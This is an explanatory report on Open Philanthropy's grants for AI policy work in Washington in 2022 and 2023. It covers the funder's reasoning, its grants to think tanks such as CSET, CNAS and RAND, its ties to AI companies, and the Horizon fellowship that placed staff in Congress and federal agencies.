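# Open Philanthropy's funding of AI policy work in Washington, 2022 to 2023

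## The funder and its reasons for working in Washington

Open Philanthropy was a San Francisco grantmaker that directed the giving of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025. Global health has received the largest share of the money, but from 2015 the staff also made grants to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some of those grants supported people in Washington who advise the US government. The recipients included think tanks such as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the RAND Corporation, and a fellowship programme that placed specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies.

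Open Philanthropy widened this funding in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and in 2023. When Congress turned to AI rules in 2023, people paid with Open Philanthropy's money were already working on them, and journalists and some AI researchers objected that one couple's fortune was shaping the debate. Much of that argument depends on what Open Philanthropy had been trying to achieve with the money, which its staff had written down some years earlier.

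### Who chose the grants and who paid

Moskovitz and Tuna give through a foundation called Good Ventures. It has no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Stanford PACS's account of a conversation with Tuna. Open Philanthropy found and vetted grantees for it. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017).

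An employee with the title of grant investigator looked into the organisation, Open Philanthropy "recommended" the grant, and Good Ventures, in most cases, paid it. Good Ventures used the same wording in *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*, its entry for one of the grants discussed below. The two organisations were not very independent of each other. In Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the organisation's communications director wrote that for most of its history it had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Other donors hardly mattered in 2022 and 2023. When it announced the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) explained that its dedicated work with them began in earnest only in 2024, and that the growth of that work was a main reason for the change.

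Open Philanthropy is a limited liability company with several affiliated tax-exempt nonprofits, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025). By November 2025 it had directed more than $4 billion, including over $580 million to AI safety.

The word "Open" in the old name stood partly for transparency. In the early years, staff published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but they stopped as the organisation grew. The grant pages also became shorter. Open Philanthropy published a long argument with a list of its own doubts for a $55 million grant in January 2019, but only a paragraph for a $38.9 million grant to the same recipient in August 2021. Anyone trying to reconstruct its motives therefore has to rely on documents from 2019 and 2020, which predate the spending of 2022 and 2023.

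### Sign uncertainty

The main source for Open Philanthropy's reasons is *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a 2020 post by Luke Muehlhauser, who ran these grants. Muehlhauser used "AI governance" to mean the norms, policies, laws and institutions, in companies as well as governments, that shape AI's effects on society. Within that field, Open Philanthropy specifically wanted to improve the outcome of "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world's course at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did, and above all to reduce the risk of catastrophe from it.

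The definition requires AI to have a very large effect, but the AI itself need not be advanced. Muehlhauser's example was a handful of narrow, limited systems that automate parts of nuclear command in the United States and Russia and so cause an accidental nuclear war. The aim excludes most of the harm that AI was already doing in 2020, such as biased decisions, unless work on that harm also improved the odds that transformative AI would go well. Tuna still held to this order of priorities in 2025, when she told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by the Chronicle of Philanthropy, that bias and job disruption deserve attention but that the organisation's comparative advantage lies elsewhere.

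Muehlhauser had settled on an aim but could not say which policies would serve it. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might make a catastrophe less likely, but it might also hand the lead to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might bring growth and, with it, more cooperative politics, or it might leave too little time to build safeguards. A funder could therefore work for years to get a law passed and then find that it had made things worse. Muehlhauser used the term "sign uncertainty" for not knowing whether a policy's effect would be positive or negative.

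A footnote to the post gives the arithmetic. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value is

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units,

or one unit for every $25,000. Now suppose a second grant of the same size has the same 40% chance of producing 100 units, but a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm and only a 40% chance of achieving nothing. Its expected value is

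0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units,

or one unit for every $50,000. The second grant is twice as likely to do great good as great harm, and it still costs twice as much per unit of benefit. If the chance of harm rose to 40%, the expected value would be zero.

This mattered because Open Philanthropy judged grants against a minimum benefit per dollar, though in 2020 it had not settled what that minimum should be for work aimed at the long-run future. It practised what it called hits-based giving, accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. That approach allows for grants that achieve nothing, but the harm from a grant that backfires has to be subtracted from the successes. Muehlhauser reported encountering this risk more often in AI governance than in some of the funder's other areas, such as grants for technical research on AI.

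This is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, as Muehlhauser pointed out. But the footnote's probabilities are invented for illustration, and nobody had a way to measure the real ones for, say, a regulation of AI developers. Two careful people could use the same formula with different numbers and disagree about whether to support a bill.

### What the strategy paid for

Open Philanthropy responded by putting most of its effort into work that seemed useful whichever policies turned out to be right. It funded research into how AI might develop and which policy goals would help, for example at GovAI, a research centre then at Oxford University. It paid for scholarships and career advice to bring capable people into the field. It also funded training and advice for governments, such as the seminars on AI that the Wilson Center, a Washington research institution, ran for congressional staff, executive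 branch staff and some members of Congress.

The strategy did allow for advocacy. Muehlhauser also listed "research and advocacy" for goals that the staff already believed in, such as more work on how to gain high assurance that an advanced AI system will behave as intended. But the staff had no concrete list of such goals in 2020, because their views were still changing. Under this reasoning, a funder can back a particular law once it is confident of the law's effect, but the strategy does not specify how much confidence is enough.

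Muehlhauser listed 37 grants since 2015 that had AI governance among their purposes, 17 of them from 2020. Four had gone to CNAS and three to the Wilson Center. Grantees did not have to share Open Philanthropy's concerns, and Muehlhauser expected much of the funded work to address more immediate AI policy questions.

In their 2025 account of these years, *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Alexander Berger and Oehlsen quote Muehlhauser's questions about regulation and present the choice to fund research, institutions and talent as the response to them. They add that the funder gave grantees wide latitude and supported many who disagreed about the risks and the remedies. The account is sympathetic to the funder, since Berger is its chief executive and the essay belongs to a series meant in part to attract other donors. But its description of what the funder chose to support agrees with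 what Muehlhauser wrote at the time.

Muehlhauser cited a precedent from 1991. As the Soviet Union broke up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter and other scholars wrote a report for it on the control of Soviet weapons, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced the bill that created the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, usually called Nunn-Lugar, under which the United States paid to dismantle and secure Soviet weapons. By 2013 the program had eliminated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads. Muehlhauser said the example showed that governing a technology can reduce a catastrophic risk, not that AI resembles loose warheads or that AI arms control was urgent.

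The post gives too little weight to two details of the story. Carter stayed after the briefing and helped the senators' aides draft the legislation, so in the funder's own model case, informing lawmakers was barely separate from writing law. Nunn, Lugar and their aides were also already working on a similar scheme, according to a passage by Carter and William Perry that Muehlhauser quotes in a footnote. Nunn said the report had an "astounding effect" on him, but it is still hard to know how much of the result to credit to the foundations. Any claim about what AI policy grants achieved has the same problem.

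### CSET, the base from which 2022 began

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, was by far the largest product of this thinking. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch it. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency, and its director of strategy, Helen Toner, had been an analyst at Open Philanthropy.

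Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains the reasoning. The staff expected demands for government action on AI to become more frequent, and thought that whether such action did good would depend on details nobody could foresee, so they wanted well-informed advisers in place beforehand. They also thought that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and arms races. CSET was to be nonpartisan, but the funder plainly hoped that its advice would lean towards caution about those dangers. Besides publishing papers, the think tank was to prepare its staff and students for policy jobs in government.

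Sign uncertainty was a practical worry for Open Philanthropy, which feared that CSET might bring on AI regulation merely by drawing attention to the subject, and that such regulation "could be premature and might be harmful at this time". Paying for advice left this risk in place but passed the decision to people whose judgement the funder trusted, above all Matheny. The staff wrote that they would have to reconsider their support if he left. He left for the Biden White House in March 2021. Five months later Open Philanthropy recommended its second-largest grant to CSET, by then led by Dewey Murdick. The short page for that grant contains no record of any reconsideration.

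Sources differ on the total. In 2021 CSET announced that Open Philanthropy had increased its grant by $42 million, and press accounts have added this to the launch grant to reach $97 million. Open Philanthropy's own pages show that it recommended $8 million in January 2021 and a further $38.92 million over three years in August, which makes $46.92 million for the year and $101.92 million altogether. The itemised pages are probably more reliable, but on either figure CSET is very much Open Philanthropy's creation. Both 2021 grants were for general support, so CSET could spend them on any of its work. By the time of the announcement, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff, and former employees were working at the National Security Council, in the White House science office and in Congress.

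Open Philanthropy seems to have made no new grant to CSET in 2022 or 2023. In July 2025, its page for the launch grant listed only two later awards to the centre, both from 2021. That list may be incomplete, but CSET had little need for another award because the August 2021 money was meant to last until 2024. CSET's new grants in 2023 were small and came from other funders: $250,000 from the Rockefeller Foundation in November, for work on the federal government's use of generative AI, and $300,000 from the Hewlett Foundation in December. So as Washington took up AI in 2022 and 2023, CSET was working with money that Open Philanthropy had committed before ChatGPT existed.

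### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

The funder was also connected to two of the companies that any AI rules would cover. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company Asana in 2016, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a little-known nonprofit laboratory, $30 million. Mike Levine, a spokesman for the funder, told Politico that the money was a grant for safety work, not an equity investment. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for years, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025).

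The links to Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, were closer. Moskovitz invested in its $124 million funding round in 2021. By October 2023 Muehlhauser, still in charge of Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, by then Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with her brother Dario, its chief executive. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, as Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, noted in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). Matheny, who had become head of RAND, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, in September 2023.

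Moskovitz told Politico that any return on the Anthropic investment would go back into philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The transfer supports his claim that he was not investing for personal gain, but it came after 2022 and 2023, and the charity still has more to give away when Anthropic prospers. Muehlhauser's position is harder to dismiss than the money, because he chose which AI policy work to fund while owing a director's duties to a company that the policy would affect.

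## Grants to think tanks before and after ChatGPT

Open Philanthropy had already funded CSET, and its new think-tank grants in 2022 and 2023 went to other organisations. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the main recipients were CNAS, which works on national security, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. Afterwards, they were the Institute for Progress, a young think tank that works on science and innovation, and RAND, a much older and larger research organisation that does a lot of work for the federal government. The table also includes Rethink Priorities, a research group whose AI team became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in 2023.

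| Recipient | Award date | Amount | Term | Stated purpose | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Endowment | March 2022 | $597,717 | 2 years | Research on international AI governance | AI risk |
| Rethink Priorities | March 2022 | $2,728,319 | 2 years | More research on AI governance | AI risk |
| CNAS | July 2022 | $4,816,710, later $5,149,398 | 3 years | Work on AI policy and governance | AI risk |
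| Institute for Progress | March 2023 | $7,800,000, later $9,341,660 | 3 years | General support | Innovation policy |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5,500,000 | None stated | Fellowships and research on emerging technology | AI risk |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | $154,801 | None stated | AI governance research, mainly on hardware security | AI risk |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10,000,000, later $14,000,000 | None stated | Biosecurity | Biosecurity |
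| RAND | October 2023 | $10,500,000 | None stated | "Multiple initiatives" | AI risk |
| IAPS | January 2024 | $2,916,898, later $3,011,895 | None stated | Salaries and operating costs | AI risk |

"AI risk" is short for Open Philanthropy's "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence" programme, which included Muehlhauser's grants. Where the table has two amounts, the second is more recent. Open Philanthropy sometimes changed a figure long after the award, so press reports from 2023 and later grant pages can give different amounts for the same grant without either being wrong.

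### Carnegie and CNAS in 2022

The Carnegie grant was small and conventional. It funded one research project, led by Matt Sheehan, according to Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2022)*, an entry in a database of the funder's grants.

CNAS received far more money, with fewer restrictions. Its July 2022 grant had to go to AI policy and governance, but the published terms did not tie it to a particular paper, researcher or policy position. Open Philanthropy first listed the grant as $4,816,710. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* (2022) gives a higher figure, dating from April 2024, of $5,149,398, or about $1.7 million a year.

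The funder had known CNAS for five years by then. In August 2017 it paid for Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, to write *Technology Roulette*, a report for the national security community on the risk of losing control of advanced technology. Open Philanthropy followed this with $400,352 so that Danzig could take the report's ideas to US officials and to security leaders abroad. The grants specifically for AI were much smaller:

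- Open Philanthropy recommended a planning grant of $24,350 to explore possible projects on AI governance.
- In October 2020 CNAS received $116,744 for work by its researcher Paul Scharre, the subject of Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects* (2020).
- In September 2021 it received $101,187 for an 18-month working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on military AI. The group was to look for measures that would prevent miscalculation between states, according to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* (2021).

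These three grants total $242,281, and the July 2022 grant was about 21 times as large. Open Philanthropy seems to have tried CNAS out on small projects and then funded a whole programme of work. It made the July 2022 grant more than four months before ChatGPT's release. Because the grant ran for three years, CNAS had this funding throughout the congressional debates of 2023.

### The Institute for Progress

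Open Philanthropy had backed the Institute for Progress when it was new. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress — Policy Research* (2021) records $2,215,000 over 18 months from October 2021, for research and advocacy on subjects such as immigration and science policy. That funding was due to end around April 2023, so the institute would have needed a renewal at about the time of its next award, in March 2023, regardless of developments in AI.

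Good Ventures first listed the institute's renewal as a single grant of $7.8 million over three years, but Open Philanthropy later described three grants totalling $9,341,660. On the later figure, the institute's annual support roughly doubled, from about $1.5 million to $3.1 million. The renewal was general support under innovation policy, a programme that Open Philanthropy launched in 2023 with nearly the opposite emphasis to its AI risk programme. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) describes the innovation programme's aim as speeding up growth and innovation "without unduly increasing risks from emerging technology".

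Good Ventures' first listing of the renewal mentioned the institute's research on high-skill immigration, biosecurity and metascience (the study of how science works), but not AI. The institute did take up AI that year, and its co-chief executive, Caleb Watney, testified on 18 October 2023 at a House Science Committee hearing on managing the risks of AI. *Written Testimony of Caleb Watney* (Watney, 2023) still describes the institute's focus as innovation policy, and includes steering emerging technologies as part of its mission.

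The Institute for Progress' larger AI effort seems to have come later. Tim Fist, who went on to direct its emerging technology policy, was still a fellow at CNAS in 2023, working on how to govern AI through computing hardware, according to a conference biography from SEMI (2023), the chip industry's association. The institute's *Tim Fist* confirms that he moved there. Its *Emerging Technology* dates the second part of *Compute in America*, the institute's series on building AI infrastructure, to October 2024.

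So AI was probably a minor part of the institute's work when it received the money. Open Philanthropy did not divide the grant by subject, and general support could have paid for Watney's testimony. But a total for AI policy that includes the full $9.3 million also counts a lot of work on visas and research funding.

### RAND and Matheny's discretion

Open Philanthropy called its payments to RAND "gifts" and let Jason Matheny, RAND's president, decide how to spend them. Matheny had left CSET for the White House, where he oversaw policy on technology and national security, with posts at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He moved to RAND in 2022.

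Open Philanthropy's published reasons for the April 2023 gift were almost entirely about Matheny's career. It wrote that it had "been impressed with Matheny's past work on technology and security" at the intelligence research agency, CSET and the White House, and that it thought RAND was well placed to use the money. It published no expected results or reservations.

Open Philanthropy had explained a grant to RAND much more fully in 2014, when Good Ventures gave $103,000 for a study of marijuana legalisation in Vermont. *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* discusses what would happen without the grant (a cheaper team would write the report) and what might go wrong (Vermont might never legalise). The staff also wrote that RAND's rates "strike us as fairly high". Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than fifty times as much in April 2023 and explained the grant in two short paragraphs. By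 then it was backing a person rather than a project, as it had with CSET.

Matheny used the April money to start a training programme in technology policy and a research fund to produce information for policymakers on emerging technology and security, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023). The October gift of $10.5 million went to the same two initiatives, as well as the Pardee RAND Graduate School and a new centre for research on China, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). Neither entry gives the amount that went to each.

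This makes the RAND money hard to classify. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described the April gift as money to research "potential risks from advanced AI", but that phrase was the name of the funder's programme. Matheny described wider uses, and a graduate school or a China centre may do much work unrelated to AI. The $16 million from the two gifts is better read as the most RAND could have spent on AI policy from this source.

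This discretion formally gave Open Philanthropy less say over RAND's research than a grant for a named project would have. But Open Philanthropy had worked with Matheny since CSET's launch and knew his views well, so it had little need to specify topics. The arrangement also placed a lot of trust in one man with several roles. By the second gift, Matheny had been on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust for a month. He was also on the board of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, another Open Philanthropy grantee, by the time the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) wrote to him about RAND's AI work.

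Open Philanthropy kept to this design afterwards, leaving Matheny to choose how each gift was used. It gave RAND another $2.5 million in 2024 for the training programme and research fund. It gave a further $2.5 million in May 2025 for the same four uses as the October 2023 gift, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025). It also gave $6 million that Matheny allocated to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

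### The biosecurity gift

Politico's article also reported a $10 million gift to RAND in May 2023 for biosecurity, separate from the $10.5 million gift in October. The article, published on 13 October 2023, put the year's gifts to RAND for AI and biosecurity at more than $15 million, which fits the $5.5 million given in April plus the $10 million in May. Including the October gift would bring the total to $26 million.

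The two gifts also came from different parts of Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser recommended the October gift. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led its work on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, recommended the other, which Matheny used for policy and technical research and training in that field. Open Philanthropy listed the biosecurity gift at $14 million by May 2024, so it had probably added $4 million since Politico's report.

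RAND's total from Open Philanthropy for 2023 is therefore $26 million, or $30 million with the later figure. The September 2024 Senate letter's figure of $16 million for AI is correct for the two AI gifts but excludes biosecurity. The subjects overlap, since one of the main fears about advanced AI is that it could help someone make a biological weapon. But Open Philanthropy budgeted for them separately, so any total for AI policy that includes the biosecurity money should be labeled that way.

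### How IAPS paid its way in 2023

IAPS began publishing research in late September 2023 and received its first direct grant from Open Philanthropy in January 2024. Open Philanthropy initially published the grant as $2,916,898. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2024) lists the revised figure of $3,011,895, from July 2024.

Before that, the money came through Rethink Priorities, which also does research on animal welfare and global health. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) grew out of Rethink Priorities' AI governance team (Rethink Priorities, 2023). The new think tank kept Rethink Priorities, whose board oversaw it, as its fiscal sponsor, using the sponsor's charitable status and administration.

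Open Philanthropy had been funding this team's work for some time. It gave Rethink Priorities an early contract worth $612,185, partly because it hoped the research would inform its own strategy for AI policy grants. In March 2022 it recommended the two-year grant of $2,728,319 to expand the research. It then added $154,801 for work on hardware security features, an award that Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — AI Governance Research (2023)* dates to April 2023. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, traced the new think tank's funding to the March 2022 grant.

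Rethink Priorities expected to spend about $11.4 million in 2023, including roughly $2.6 million (23%) on AI. If it spread the two-year grant evenly, the two Open Philanthropy grants for AI governance covered about $1.5 million of the AI spending. Some of the rest may have come from Open Philanthropy too, as it was Rethink Priorities' largest funder. IAPS did not take money from for-profit organisations, so AI companies did not fund it directly.

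At its launch the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) had teams for AI regulation, for international governance and China, and for "compute governance", which means using control over advanced chips to govern AI. Its staff worked in San Francisco, London, Oxford and Washington. Matsakis reported, citing an unnamed source, that IAPS was coordinating with CNAS, and neither organisation replied to her. Rethink Priorities' tax filing for 2023, reproduced in Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, supports at least part of this. IAPS staff were writing a paper with CNAS on mechanisms built into chips, and CNAS co-hosted roundtables where IAPS researchers could brief others on their findings. Such cooperation is normal for two think tanks with a shared interest, but it means that the number of Open Philanthropy grantees working on a question overstates the number of independent views on it.

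Direct support grew quickly in 2024. Open Philanthropy added $828,049 in April, and a $2.1 million grant to Rethink Priorities that year also covered IAPS and several other programmes (Open Philanthropy, 2024).

### How much the funding grew, and why

Think-tank funding either doubled or rose sixfold after ChatGPT's release, depending on what one counts. The sums below use the later amounts, except for the biosecurity gift, which is included at its original $10 million. They compare the eleven months of 2022 before the release with the thirteen months from the release to the end of 2023.

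| What the count includes | January to November 2022 | December 2022 to December 2023 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie, CNAS, Institute for Progress and RAND, without biosecurity | $5.75 million | $25.34 million | 4.4 |
| The same, with RAND's biosecurity gift | $5.75 million | $35.34 million | 6.1 |
| AI risk programme only | $5.75 million | $16.00 million | 2.8 |
| AI risk programme only, with Rethink Priorities | $8.48 million | $16.15 million | 1.9 |

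The last row is the fairest measure of money for AI policy research, because it leaves out grants from other programmes and includes the team that became IAPS. It may still exaggerate the growth, because RAND spent part of the gifts it received on training, while the 2022 figure omits a $2.0 million grant that the Wilson Center received in January 2022 to train people in AI policy. Including that grant lowers the ratio to about 1.5.

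RAND accounts for all of the increase. The AI risk programme's only other award to these think tanks in the thirteen months after ChatGPT's release was the $154,801 for Rethink Priorities. Whether ChatGPT caused the growth therefore depends mostly on why RAND received two large gifts in 2023.

One plausible explanation is Matheny's move to RAND. Open Philanthropy had already backed him at CSET, and in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, he took over RAND, which had far greater reach. Open Philanthropy might well have made a large gift even if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT that November.

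Open Philanthropy's finances also complicate the timing. Its available assets fell by about half during 2022. In November, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and with it the FTX Future Fund, which had become a major funder of work on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars in the long run. Its disappearance left good projects without money, which made each remaining dollar more valuable. Berger wrote that early in 2023 Open Philanthropy lifted a pause on new commitments in this area. The pause may have delayed some of the grants made that spring. Because FTX failed in the same month that ChatGPT appeared, comparing award dates before and after November 2022 cannot separate the effects of the two events.

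Berger's review also casts doubt on a general surge. The expansion in 2023 was "more about staffing than funding", and grants to reduce catastrophic risks had not yet increased much. The portfolio had already grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while its programme staff had only doubled, so Open Philanthropy was short of people to find and vet new grants. Giving a trusted president full discretion over a large gift takes little staff time, which may help explain the design of the RAND gifts, though Berger does not make the connection.

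ChatGPT probably did have some effect. Berger wrote that the public interest in AI had surprised the organisation, though the technical progress had not, and that the rapid advances made him personally expect larger effects from AI. New legislation and international meetings had also made policy work look more promising. The second RAND gift, nearly twice the size of the first, came in October 2023, when Congress was busy with AI. The money probably went to RAND because Matheny was there, and the new political interest probably explains some of its size. The date when he and Muehlhauser first discussed a gift would be better evidence than the award dates.

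In his March 2024 review, Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy planned to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years if it found enough good projects. In 2025 it renewed its support for CNAS with $8,324,325 over three years, according to Good Ventures.

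## Paying for policy fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks

In 2021, Open Philanthropy announced its Technology Policy Fellowship, which recruited people who knew about AI or biosecurity and taught them how Washington makes policy. It then paid their salaries for up to two years while they worked in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) already placed scientists in Congress and the agencies, and TechCongress placed technologists in Congress. In August 2021 Open Philanthropy told prospective applicants that its fellowship would feel much like those two. Unlike them, it would also place fellows in think tanks, and it would favour people who shared Open Philanthropy's focus on the long-term effects of a few technologies.

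The staff expected much of the benefit to come from fellows' later careers, which they hoped would include time in government. This suited a funder that was unsure which policies to back, but the benefit then depended heavily on who the fellows were.

### From application to placement

Open Philanthropy advertised the first round on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Recent graduates could apply to be junior fellows at think tanks. People with several years' experience could apply for placements in Congress, agencies or think tanks. Applicants did not need a background in policy, because the staff thought it was easier to teach someone about congressional committees than to change how that person communicates. For one of the essays, applicants had to propose a specific policy on AI, biosecurity or a related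 technology for the US government to pursue.

Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the programme page for people starting in 2023, gives the terms for each track.

| Track | Training | Time to find a host | First term | Longest stay | Yearly stipend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 3 weeks, full time | 3 weeks | 12 months | 24 months | $105,000 |
| Federal agency | 10 weeks, part time | 2 months | 12 months | 24 months | $105,000 |
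| Think tank | 10 weeks, part time | 2 months | 12 months | 24 months | $105,000 |
| Think tank, junior | 10 weeks, part time | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months | $70,000 |

Fellows also received $15,000 a year towards health care, and smaller sums for moving to Washington and for professional development. The pay was deliberately modest by technology industry standards. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the fellowship, said in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that a higher salary would attract people who would not stay on for government wages afterwards.

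After the training, fellows had to find their own hosts. The staff discussed possible offices with each fellow, coached them for interviews and introduced them to hiring managers, but the host decided whether to accept them. Anyone who found no host in time had to leave the programme, though all 15 finalists in the first round found one. Extending a placement beyond the first term required the agreement of the fellow, the host and Open Philanthropy.

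### The first class

Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the 2022 class, or about $191,000 per fellow. The money covered grants to the fellows, grants to some of their hosts and the cost of running the programme. Ten of the 15 fellows worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Two fellows went to Congress, three to federal agencies and the other ten to think tanks.

Both congressional fellows went to the Senate. Max Katz, an astrophysicist who had worked at the chipmaker Nvidia, joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, where he also supported the Senate AI Caucus. Julia Pan, who had helped start-ups sell to the government, went to the Commerce Committee's subcommittee on space and science. In the executive branch, Lisa Einstein joined the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the other two, both biosecurity fellows, went to the Defense Department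 and the Department of Health and Human Services. The placements began in the summer of 2022, according to Open Philanthropy, months before ChatGPT appeared.

The ten think-tank fellows went to seven organisations. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Carnegie Endowment and the Brookings Institution took two each. CSET, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, took one each.

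Not all of the work was about advanced AI, and some was not about AI at all. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that one fellow had helped run the health department's programme of free COVID tests and masks, and that others had worked on checking AI tools for fairness and on technology infrastructure in Africa.

### Horizon takes over

Zwetsloot had been on the team that launched CSET, where he studied the AI workforce and helped with hiring. He found that technical people with no policy experience were risky to hire, and that there were few programmes to send them to. He had no legal entity when he proposed a fellowship, so Open Philanthropy ran the first round under its name, with Zwetsloot's team as consultants. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit formed in 2022 with Zwetsloot as executive director, then took over the programme. Its first board was Zwetsloot, his managing director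 Joan Gass, and Helen Toner, who had worked at both Open Philanthropy and CSET.

Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF*, its tax return for July 2022 to June 2023, lists a payment of $11,837,990 to Horizon for general support, about four times the cost of the first class. Grant databases date the payment to 2023, but it almost certainly arrived in 2022. Horizon's own return for calendar 2022, reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, reports contributions of $11,937,990 and $11.8 million in cash at the end of December. The other $100,000 in contributions matches a 2022 grant from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, so the two payments account for all the contributions Horizon received that year.

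Whether ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 set off a surge in funding depends partly on when Horizon received its share of the fellowship money. Open Philanthropy's AI risk awards to think tanks alone roughly doubled after the release. With the fellowship money included, the total falls by about 30%, from $23.3 million to $16.2 million, if Horizon was paid before the release. If it was paid in December, the total rises about two and a half times. Some of the fellowship money paid for biosecurity fellows, so neither total is purely for AI. Horizon's share, the largest payment for fellows, came at least three months before Congress heard from most of them.

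Horizon did not need to spend its launch money quickly. In 2023 it took in slightly more than the $4.2 million it spent, and it ended the year with $11.9 million in net assets. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Open Philanthropy was always meant to be one funder among several. By the end of 2023, at least 73% of all the funding Horizon had received had come from Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund.

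The programme seems to have kept people in policy. Founders Pledge's undated evaluation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, counts more than 50 fellows placed and finds that everyone who had finished stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to donors, and it thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. Many fellows had applied because they wanted such a career, so some would have found one anyway.

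### Who may pay a government fellow

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 lets federal agencies temporarily borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and other outside bodies. The outside body can keep paying the person, so a donor's money can support someone doing an agency's work. Politico's October 2023 report, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, said the law lets nonprofits like Horizon pay fellows on Capitol Hill, but did not explain how a law about lending staff to agencies would cover congressional offices.

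The payments to the first class suggest that it did not, at least in 2022. Good Ventures Foundation paid 11 of the 15 fellows directly during the year covered by its return, including $59,025 to Katz and $85,538 to Pan. The three agency fellows are not on that list. An IPA assignment requires an outside employer that can lend the person, and a foundation's grant to an individual does not create one. So the agency fellows were probably paid through an outside employer, while the Senate fellows relied on Congress's own practice of accepting fellows whom outsiders pay. Amending the IPA might therefore not affect the congressional placements.

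Ben Buchanan's post in the Biden White House was funded differently from the fellowships, although critics of the network have grouped them together. According to government documents reported in April 2026, the government reimbursed Georgetown University for his White House work, so no donor was paying his salary. One can still object to how many people moved between Georgetown and the administration, but that objection concerns networks and hiring.

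### What the 2023 fellows did

By October 2023, Horizon fellows were working for Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer with AI legislation. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, was working for Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who had just proposed licences for advanced AI. Politico also found current and former fellows at the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

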